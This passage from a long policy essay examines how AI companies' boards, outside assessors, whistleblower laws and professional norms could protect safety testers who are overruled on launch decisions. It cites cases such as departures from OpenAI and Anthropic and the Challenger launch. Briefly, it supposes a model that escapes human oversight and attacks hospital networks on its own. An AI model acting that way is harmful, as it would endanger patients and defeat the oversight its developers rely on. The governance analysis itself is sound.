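Bank regulators have tried to make this kind of oversight less dependent on management. Under Federal Reserve rules, a large American bank's parent company must have a risk committee that meets at least quarterly, with an independent chair and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex firm. Its main advantage over the SSC is that the bank's chief risk officer reports directly to it as well as to the chief executive, and so can bring the directors bad news without anyone's permission. At OpenAI, the head of safety systems reports up through the research organisation, and the company's leadership briefs the SSC.

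A risk officer's direct access to the board helps only if somebody holds the post. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had a risk committee but no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank's directors did not receive adequate information from management or hold it to account. Banks also have supervisors who examine their books directly and can order changes, while AI companies have nothing quite like that.

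### Giving directors their own sources

Reserving board seats for safety specialists is the most obvious remedy. American securities rules take a milder approach, requiring listed companies to disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert. A specialist can tell the other directors when an answer is evasive. But they may stop asking questions and leave safety to her, and she may share the assumptions of the people she oversees. Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021 and was later a trustee at Anthropic. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, began as part of a research centre he founded. These ties don't make him a poor choice, but they show how few candidates have no connection to the industry. A second specialist from aviation or nuclear safety would bring different habits.

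A committee like the SSC would benefit more from having its own staff, because staff would address its lack of time as well as its lack of knowledge. With a launch every eight weeks, four analysts would together have 32 weeks of working time for each model, compared with three and a half days for a director. The committee would have to hire the analysts itself and control their budget. There is a precedent for this, since audit committees of listed American companies already have the right to engage advisers at the company's expense. The analysts would also need access to the logs, which a company might resist for fear of leaks.

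Private meetings with safety staff would be even easier to arrange. The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet periodically with internal and outside auditors, separately from management. A safety committee could do the same with the head of safety and with individual testers in turn. If the meetings are routine, nobody looks disloyal for attending one. The directors who attend also have to be independent of management. Anthropic's current policy requires at least one recipient of a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to be a board member, but the board has included Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

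Outside auditors can check what both managers and staff tell the board. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessment rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees. Directors most need to know whom the assessors answer to. A financial auditor works for the audit committee, which can dismiss it. If safety assessors work for the executives who invited them, the directors get another report that has passed through management.

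The White House accord of September 29, 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, calls for a board committee, an outside auditor and internal controls, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. As reported, it also seems to let a company appoint a committee of three directors who are not safety specialists, have little time for the work, meet quarterly and hear only from the chief executive.

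That arrangement would not have helped the hypothetical company's directors. An analyst who worked for the board could have read the tester's logs in the twelve days before the launch and told the directors, without the chief executive in the room, which of the two figures she would trust.

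## Resignation, public warning and legal protection

If the directors approve the launch after reading both figures, they have considered the tester's case and rejected it. She can accept the decision, keep arguing, or resign. If she resigns, she can leave quietly or tell the public why.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave this choice its usual names in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to get the organisation to change. Hirschman had wondered why Nigeria's railways gave poor service even though lorries competed with them for freight. He concluded that the competition was part of the problem, because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries. The railways could manage without them because the state covered the losses.

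### Why a threat to leave can work better than leaving

A manager has reason to listen to a tester he can't easily replace. She knows how the model fails, a rival may hire her, and the launch could slip while somebody else learns her job. If enough employees threaten to leave together, they can overturn even a board's decision, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they forced the board to take Sam Altman back as chief executive. But they used that power against the directors who were supposed to oversee him. A single tester has little of it unless her colleagues would leave with her.

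An employee who resigns can no longer threaten to leave or object to the next launch. Suppose a team has 20 testers, five of whom would press an objection over a borderline result, and the company assigns four testers at random to each launch. At least one of the five will work on about 72% of launches. If three of them resign in protest and the company replaces them with people who wouldn't object, the figure falls to 37%. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people who feel strongly are more likely to leave and candidates who agree with them may not apply.

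Hirschman also saw a reason to stay. A customer who stops using a bad railway no longer suffers from it, but a researcher who leaves an AI company still has to live with its models. She may reasonably believe that the company would behave worse without her. However, this belief can justify staying through almost anything, and Hirschman thought it had led American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War to stay in their posts too long.

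### Five public departures

A public resignation combines leaving with speaking out, but each person can do it only once at a given company. Five since 2024 drew wide attention, and the complaints differed more than the headlines suggested.

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, explained his departure in May 2024. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic later that month. Of the five complaints, his came closest to being about a safety decision, because it concerned how much attention and computing power OpenAI gave to safety research.

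Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI's governance team a month earlier because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He later made a more specific claim, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026, on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she worried that a business built on advertising would be tempted to exploit the medical fears and personal troubles users had confided to the chatbot, though she didn't consider advertising immoral. OpenAI had already said that advertisements wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers wouldn't see conversations. Hitzig's complaint was about a business model and its effect on users, so it fell outside the catastrophic risks that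 safety frameworks mainly cover.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned the same day. In his letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He did not name any decision he thought was wrong. Anthropic thanked him for his work and told CNN that he had not been its head of safety.

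Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, rather than on a safety team. He had done this for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and suggested that a temporary pause in improving models might even be necessary. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares in the company would have vested. He therefore had no Anthropic shares that could gain value if he exaggerated the power of its technology, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

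Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His warning was a forecast about the industry, so the headline's word "whistleblower" applies to him only loosely.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger was speaking for himself, not the company. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict. If both men are right about the danger, Hubinger probably has a better chance than Coxon of influencing Anthropic's next model, because he still worked there when he replied.

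It is hard to show that any of these departures changed a safety decision. OpenAI's board announced its first Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, 11 days after Leike's public criticism, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause training 15 days after Sharma resigned, so his letter evidently didn't stop the company from loosening its policy. The clearest change followed Kokotajlo's departure and concerned what former employees may say.

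### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Kokotajlo left, OpenAI asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused, which put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Companies often pay departing staff extra in return for such a promise. OpenAI's version was harsher because employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

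In May 2024, Vox published the terms of OpenAI's agreement with departing employees. Those who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they were silent because they were content or because they had signed. Vox also reported that OpenAI could exclude former employees from the share sales it arranged. While a company is private, such sales may be the only way for them to turn their shares into cash.

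Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the provision allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such a provision and had his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but the company had still used the terms with departing staff.

A clause can keep people quiet even if the company never enforces it. If a former employee with $2 million in shares thinks there is a 5% chance of losing them over one critical post, the expected loss from posting is $100,000.

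On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed its exit agreement. It released them from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. This is good evidence that leaving and speaking out can together change a policy, although it also took leaked documents and several days of bad publicity, along with one man's refusal to sign. Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included similar promises, and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

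### The four demands of the "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

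They asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of them over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested shares. They should set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They should support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets. And they should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

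OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Two weeks earlier, the company had met much of the signatories' demand on criticism. Its anonymous hotline partly meets their demand on reporting, but the company runs the hotline, and the signatories also wanted a way to report concerns to outsiders.

The demand about publishing confidential information is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. An employee who is wrong could publish a method of attack, and nobody could undo that. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous procedure, if one exists. But without some prospect of publicity, a company could ignore every complaint.

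### Whom the laws protect

Legislators have since taken up parts of the argument. The table lists the main rules. The California and EU rules are in force, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and the federal bill has not passed.

| Rules | Who can report | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and general labour law | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; all employees if a law is broken | Danger from a "catastrophic risk"; breaches of law, including SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authority, or a superior or colleague with power to act | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
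| EU: Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act, or acts that defeat its purpose | Employer or authority; the public in some cases | Set by national law; employer must disprove retaliation |
| New York: general labour law, since the RAISE Act has no section of its own | Employees, former employees and contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor or public body | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
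| Illinois: SB 315 and general Whistleblower Act | Staff defined as in California; all employees under the general act | Breaches of SB 315 or other law; substantial and specific danger | Superior or government agency | Reinstatement, back pay, damages; state penalties |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Breaches of federal law; poor response to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Superior, regulator, law enforcement or Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

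In California, only a "covered employee" has the broader right to report a danger. The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The tester qualifies, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the definition probably covers most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to settle its limits.

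SB 53 also leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models. California Assembly staff listed their removal among the amendments to the bill, which Anthropic supported. Critics told the San Francisco Public Press that such late changes had weakened the protections they wanted (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

New York's original RAISE Act had a section protecting employees, contractors and others, but legislators removed it from the final version, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The loss matters less than it would elsewhere because New York's general whistleblower law covers serious dangers as well as illegal acts, and the state had already extended it to contractors and former employees, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors*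 (2021) reported.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315) copies California's definition of a covered employee. According to FMG's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation and $3 million for repeated ones, but individuals can't sue under the act. A tester who suffered retaliation would probably sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which legislators amended to cover breaches of the new act. Since 2025, the Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who report a danger in good faith.

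### A lawful release that the tester thinks reckless

Suppose the invented company's published framework lets managers decide which test runs count. The company files every report the law requires, releases the model at 17.5%, and breaks no law. The tester believes that a criminal could use the model to shut down a hospital network, and that the worst such attack might kill 30 people. She wants to tell a government official.

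In California, SB 53 wouldn't protect her. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even if she expected 60 deaths, the attack wouldn't count, because a person would be directing it and SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. She would have a better claim if she feared that the model would escape and attack the hospitals on its own.

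She might also reconsider whether the release was lawful. SB 53 bars large developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company published the 17.5% figure without mentioning the two excluded runs, she could argue that it misled the public, and California protects any employee who has reasonable cause to suspect a breach and reports it. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and the company has a specialist's written opinion that excluding the runs was reasonable.

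New York law would protect her if she reasonably believed that the release posed a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The law sets no minimum number of deaths. She would usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor before going to a public body, and she has already done so several times. In Illinois, the general Whistleblower Act would probably protect her for the same reason, whether or not SB 315 covered the release.

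In the European Union, she would have to connect the danger to the AI Act. The act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so she could argue that releasing this one after a disputed test breached that duty. The Whistleblower Directive also covers conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules, which fits this case well. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, even if they were mistaken. However, the directive takes effect through national laws, which may be of little use to a tester employed and dismissed in San Francisco.

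The U.S. Congress's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company had failed "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. The company would point out that a reviewer had read the logs and the board had considered her objection, which looks like an appropriate response. A good internal procedure might therefore weaken her claim, although she would need only a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond appropriately.

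If she went to a newspaper instead, the American rules in the table would not protect her. The EU directive would protect her in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities had failed to act in time or she reasonably believed the public was in imminent danger. AIWI wants Congress to add a similar exception to the federal bill.

Legal protection also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a tester's report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the emergency services office, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear power to make companies change what they are doing. So a tester could keep her job after reporting a reckless but lawful release, and the model could still stay in use.

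### What she could recover

In the earlier example, dismissal would have cost the tester $1 million, with $900,000 in shares and $100,000 in lost pay. The federal bill would give her double back pay with interest, or a little over $200,000, and compensatory damages might cover the shares. If she still wanted to work there and a court reinstated her with her old seniority, she could continue earning the shares.

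California's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 1% of her loss and negligible for a large AI company. A lawsuit is the more serious threat. Under the section that FindLaw reproduces, a covered employee only has to show that her disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate, independent reason.

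This rule matters in contested dismissals because employers usually cite some other misconduct. If the company said the tester had mishandled data, it would need strong evidence that it had dismissed others who did the same but never complained. A California court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees. Temporary relief could matter more than damages that arrive years later. The federal bill would make the tester wait up to 180 days for the Department of Labor before suing.

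### Secrecy and security

AI companies have good reasons to keep much of this information secret. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without its protections. A detailed account of how a tester broke into a simulated hospital network would help a real attacker. In September 2026, two US senators proposed making large AI contractors to the Pentagon report acute security risks, including incidents involving insiders, within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. If an employee copied logs, a company with such a duty would be quicker to treat it as a security incident, whatever the employee's motive.

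The American rules in the table deal with this mainly by limiting who may receive the information. An official can read a dangerous test result without publishing it, and California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. The federal bill protects only a "lawful act", so an employee who broke into a colleague's account to get evidence could lose protection.

Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The hypothetical release violates no law, so even if New York law forbids the company to punish the tester for her report, the federal immunity may not cover the logs she attached. She would be safer describing the test and telling the official which records to request.

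SB 53 also bars contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, and the federal bill would prevent employers from using arbitration agreements to keep disputes over such disclosures out of court. These provisions protect reports to officials and superiors, but not public criticism. A company that let a departing tester go to the authorities could probably still ask her to promise never to criticise it on social media, as OpenAI did until May 2024. AIWI has proposed that the federal law forbid confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements that discourage protected reports, modelled on an existing Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule.

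### The federal bill and the first claims

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

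In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes eventually. That bill has stalled too. In July, a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, because Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to its funding, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* explains.

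A draft House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, includes whistleblower protections. For three years, it would also override state laws on the development of AI models, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If courts decided that the override covered SB 53's employee protections, Californians would have to rely on the federal protections instead.

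The best-known complaint so far came in July 2024, when anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. They said OpenAI had required employees to get its consent before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any action.

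A closer parallel to the tester is Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robotics company Figure AI, who sued the company in California in November 2025. He alleged that Figure fired him after he warned that its humanoid robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it fired him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

No retaliation lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower section appears to have become public. The section took effect only in January 2026, and employees may settle privately or decide that a lawsuit would end their careers in a small industry. A safety researcher who sued would have to show that she had made a protected disclosure before the company dismissed her. An argument with her manager about whether two runs should count might not qualify.

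## Whether safety staff can have the autonomy of a profession

Whistleblower law helps a tester only after her managers have overruled her. A hospital doctor seldom needs it to defend a diagnosis, because her managers have no authority to change one. If AI safety staff had the same autonomy, the vice-president in the invented company would have had to persuade another tester to discount the two runs instead of doing it himself.

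### How occupations gain control of their work

Eliot Freidson, an American sociologist known for his studies of doctors, contrasts three ways of controlling work in *Professionalism* (2001): consumers are in command in a free market, managers are in command in a bureaucracy, and specialised workers control their own work in a profession.

Freidson (1989), in *Theory and the Professions*, sets out what professional autonomy requires. The work must require judgement and abstract knowledge, which members of the occupation teach in universities. Members need a near-exclusive right to perform certain tasks, and nobody outside the occupation may supervise or evaluate how they do them. The invented company does not meet these conditions, because a vice-president reinterprets the tester's results and has power over the tester's career.

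Expertise alone doesn't give an occupation this autonomy. Freidson observed that only soldiers, police and some criminals have power of their own. Other occupations have to form an association and persuade those who do have power, above all the state, to protect them. They argue that outsiders can't judge the work and that members will put the public first, and they write codes of ethics to make that promise believable. Freidson admitted that professions rarely, if ever, live up to these claims.

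Magali Larson was more suspicious of professions. *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) describes them as market projects, in which an occupation standardises its training and limits entry, and so turns scarce knowledge into income and status. Freidson accepted that professions control their markets, but he cared more about how secure their members' earnings are than about how large they are. He thought it almost meaningless to ask people to serve the common good without specifying what makes that possible, such as a reasonably secure income. His point probably applies to the tester whose objection had an expected cost of $95,000.

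Andrew Abbott shifted attention from single occupations to the rivalry between them, arguing in *The System of Professions* (1988) that they compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to diagnose and treat a type of problem. American psychiatrists, for example, took over personal troubles that people had once brought to the clergy. Occupations compete in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and one may end up with full control or only the right to advise. Machine-learning engineers, security staff, lawyers and outside auditors can all claim the question of whether a model is safe to release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group has advisory jurisdiction over that question, while the legal function runs the process for changing one of the two frameworks.

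Derber (1983), in *Managing professionals*, argues that professionals who work for an employer keep an unusual degree of discretion over technique, but lose the authority to choose their projects and clients and to make major decisions about budgets and policy. He calls this loss of control over ends ideological proletarianization. In technical proletarianization, which craft workers went through in the nineteenth century, workers lose control of the skill as well. In his account, most professionals had accepted the loss of control over ends in return for status, security and privileges, and many had come to identify with management's goals.

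This describes much of AI safety work, in which staff choose how to test a model and executives choose whether to launch it. But the invented tester has lost more than Derber's professionals did. A manager decided for her whether a network with a mistake in it makes a fair test, which is a question of technique. She could therefore demand control over technique without disputing the chief executive's right to decide on release. The gain would be modest, since many occupations have autonomy over their work without having much power, as *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* points out in discussing Freidson's early work.

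Employers can also use the language of professionalism to manage people. Evetts's *Professions in Turbulent Times* (2018) distinguishes professionalism "from within", where an occupation uses the idea to win control of its work, from professionalism "from above", where managers use it to encourage conduct they consider appropriate. Staff often welcome the label because it promises status and discretion, but then find that the organisation sets the targets and performance indicators. A vice-president who tells the tester that a true professional would respect the launch date is using professionalism from above. Evetts allows that the two kinds can reinforce each other, so a code of conduct that a company writes for its safety staff isn't worthless, even though the company can rewrite it.

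### Doctors and lawyers on the payroll

Professionals can have autonomy even when they work for an employer. Freidson writes that salaried practice is far more common than self-employment in most professions. Most American doctors are now employees, and their licences protect them. If a manager orders a doctor to change a diagnosis, she can refuse because the state medical board could revoke her licence for bad care, whoever ordered it. Firing her wouldn't help the manager much, because her replacement would also need a licence and would run the same risk. California also generally bars companies that doctors don't own from employing doctors or controlling their clinical decisions.

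A company's lawyer is in a position more like the tester's, because her client is the organisation that pays her. Most American states have some version of a rule on what she must do when her client's managers break the law. Washington Courts' *RPC 1.13 Organization as Client* requires a lawyer to refer the matter to a higher authority in the organisation if she knows that someone there is violating the law, or a legal obligation to the organisation, in a way likely to injure it substantially. She must refer it to the board if the circumstances warrant it, but she need not refer it at all if she reasonably believes that doing so is unnecessary.

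If the board insists on a clear violation, or fails to deal with it in time, the lawyer may tell outsiders, but only as much as she reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial injury to the organisation. A lawyer who reasonably believes that the company dismissed her for following the rule must take steps to ensure that the board learns of the dismissal. The D.C. Bar notes that Washington, D.C.'s version of the rule doesn't add the wider permission to tell outsiders a client's secrets.

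Congress added a federal duty in 2002, after the collapse of Enron. Under the SEC's *Final Rule*, a lawyer who represents a company before the commission and finds evidence of a material violation of securities law must report it to the chief legal officer or the chief executive. If they don't respond appropriately, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), whether a response is appropriate depends on what the lawyer reasonably believes after hearing it, so managers can't end the matter just by saying it is resolved.

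The federal duty is weaker for junior lawyers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of a subordinate attorney*, a junior must comply even when she acts on someone else's orders, but she complies by reporting the evidence to her supervising lawyer. An AI company that copied this provision would send the tester back to her own manager. No one has to tell the regulator, although a lawyer may do so in some circumstances, according to GlobalCapital's *Derivatives, Issuers & Counsel*. The commission proposed stronger provisions on reporting outside the company, but 79 law firms criticised them and it never adopted them.

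A duty to object can protect an employee better than a right to object. An employee with only a right has to choose to use it, and her manager may hold that choice against her. A lawyer whose profession requires her to object can say that any lawyer in her place would have to do the same. This doesn't always save her job. Sanford Wadler, general counsel of the laboratory-equipment maker Bio-Rad, took suspicions of bribery in China to the board's audit committee in 2013, and the company dismissed him a few months later. He won millions of dollars in court, though an appeals court overturned part of the verdict.

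Even so, the lawyer's duty wouldn't have covered the hypothetical launch, which broke no law. An official comment on Washington Courts' rule leaves business decisions to managers, even when those decisions carry serious risk, and a lawyer must ordinarily accept a decision she thinks unwise. She may still bring an important matter to the board when she has no duty to. The rule also protects the organisation, which is the lawyer's client, rather than the people an unsafe model might harm.

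A safety tester's duty to report would need a different trigger. For example, a company could require her to tell the board whenever someone removes or reinterprets a test result after seeing it and the change moves the model across a threshold. She wouldn't have to prove that anyone broke the law or that the model was dangerous. In the invented case, she would have had to report the two runs, and her manager would have known that she had to.

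### Engineers and the Challenger launch

Most American engineers have less protection than doctors or lawyers, although their mistakes can kill more people. States license engineers who offer their services to the public, but most states exempt those who work for manufacturers. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code requires engineers to put public safety first. If somebody overrules their judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, they must notify their employer and any other appropriate authority. But an unlicensed engineer can't lose a licence for ignoring the code, and can't tell her manager that she has to obey it.

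In 1972, BART, the San Francisco area's new computer-controlled rail system, dismissed three engineers who thought its testing was inadequate. They had failed to persuade their managers and had taken their concerns to a member of the board. That October, a fault in the automatic controls sent a train off the end of the track at Fremont. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association, supported the engineers in court by arguing that an engineer's duty to protect the public was part of the employment contract. The engineers settled before a judge could rule on that argument.

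Engineers can also make the same mistakes as their employers. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. NASA managers disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. During it, one of them told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then approved the launch. Hot gas escaped through a joint, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

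In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers had taken part in years of decisions that led to the disaster, which is usually told as a story about managers silencing them. Since 1981, engineers had been finding damage to the shuttle's O-rings that the design didn't allow for. Each time, they analysed it, concluded that enough margin remained and agreed to fly again. They came to expect damage that would have alarmed them at the start, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, and they mostly followed the rules as they did so. On the evening before the launch, the engineers who objected lacked the data linking cold to failure that their own professional culture required, and their earlier approvals counted against them.

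The presidential commission on the accident put more weight on commercial pressure. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer, against the views of its engineers. Both explanations can be right, since five years of accepted damage weakened the engineers' objection and pressure from a powerful customer then overrode it. A veto for Thiokol's engineers might have saved Challenger, but it would have done little to stop the earlier launches, because the engineers had approved them.

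AI testers could drift in the same way. If a company discounts runs on faulty networks at ten launches in a row and nothing bad happens, a new tester will learn to treat this as normal, without a vice-president asking her to. OpenAI's on-call staff may have done something similar in June 2026, when they advised letting the hacking evaluation continue. So professional autonomy can protect testers' judgement from managers, but testers also need colleagues from outside the company who haven't got used to the same practices.

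### AI safety work against the conditions

The table compares AI safety staff with people in three older occupations in the United States.

| Condition | Employed doctors | Company lawyers | Most engineers in industry | AI safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed knowledge | Large shared core | Statutes and precedents | Technical standards in older fields | Few agreed tests or thresholds |
| Training and entry | Degree, supervised practice, exams | Usually a law degree and a bar exam | Degree usual but seldom a legal requirement | No required course or exam |
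| Enforceable code | Yes | Yes | Only for those with a licence | Employers' rules and voluntary codes |
| Licence | Yes | Yes | Usually exempt | None |
| Association | Strong | Strong | Many, with voluntary membership | New, with no control over entry |
| Duty to the public | Mainly to patients | Mainly to the client | Stated in codes | None specific to the work |
| Work outside a few employers | Plentiful | Plentiful | Plentiful | Scarce |

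AI safety meets almost none of these conditions, though some would be easier to meet than others. An association can form in a year, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in 2025. Voluntary codes also exist. Members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, promise to treat the public good as the primary consideration. But the most the society can do to members who break that promise is expel them, and no AI company requires its testers to belong.

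Control over knowledge is a harder problem for safety staff. Freidson thought professions had an advantage over crafts because their university teachers were free to do research and so could develop the occupation's own body of knowledge. AI safety also has university researchers, but they need a company's permission to examine the most capable models in training. Outside testers such as METR need similar permission. Employers therefore control much of the evidence the occupation would need to develop its own science.

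The shortage of employers may be the most serious obstacle, because state licensing would not remove it. Freidson argued that professionals lose control of their work when their clients are few, sophisticated, organised and powerful. He cited a study of Chicago's lawyers, in which those serving large corporations had more money and prestige than neighbourhood lawyers but less power over their clients. AI safety staff work for a few of the world's most valuable companies. Even with a licence, they would probably have autonomy closer to a corporate lawyer's than a family doctor's.

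One counterargument is that a few employers competing for the same people can't treat them too badly. Jan Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. But competition helps well-known researchers more than junior testers, and it doesn't help anyone if all the companies have the same bad practice.

Outsiders also know little about how safety staff do their daily work. Freidson complained in 1989 that sociologists knew plenty about professional associations and schools but far too little about practice, and that only first-hand observation by a detached outsider would fix this. Ali and colleagues' interviews are a start, but they mostly concern ethics staff. Nobody appears to have studied a frontier company's safety team in print as thoroughly as Vaughan studied NASA.

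### Whether medicine is the right model

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made the best-known case against the comparison with medicine in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). He counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI, and noted that they were converging on the principles of medical ethics. He argued that those principles work in medicine because of the supports around them, and that AI development lacks four of these supports.

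Doctors share an aim with their patients, while AI developers serve companies whose interests can conflict with those of users. Medicine also has long-standing norms about what a good doctor does and tested methods for turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and reviews of difficult cases. Licensing boards and malpractice suits can hold doctors to account. Without such norms, methods and accountability, two AI developers can both endorse "avoid harm" and build very different products.

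Carissa Véliz, also at Oxford, was more hopeful the same year in *Three Things Digital Ethics Can Learn from Medical Ethics*. She thought codes, ethics committees and respect for people's autonomy had been key to medical ethics, and that digital ethics could copy them. Medicine's history gives her some support, since many of its safeguards for research subjects date only from the twentieth century and followed scandals. In *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), Elizabeth Seger granted that principles don't translate neatly into design rules, but argued that their main value is cultural, because they influence what developers come to regard as normal and expected.

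Seger answers the complaint about missing history better than the one about missing accountability. A culture can make a tester want to report 22.5%, but her company can still replace her. Safety staff have a small advantage over the AI developers Mittelstadt had in mind, because nearly everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help to kill thousands of people, while people disagree deeply about what makes a lending algorithm fair. But people also disagree about how likely those deaths are and how much delay is justified to prevent them. Mittelstadt proposed licensing developers of high-risk systems, rather than giving up on making AI development a profession, and asked for more attention to the ethics of companies as well as individuals.

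### Scarce skills, unions and letters

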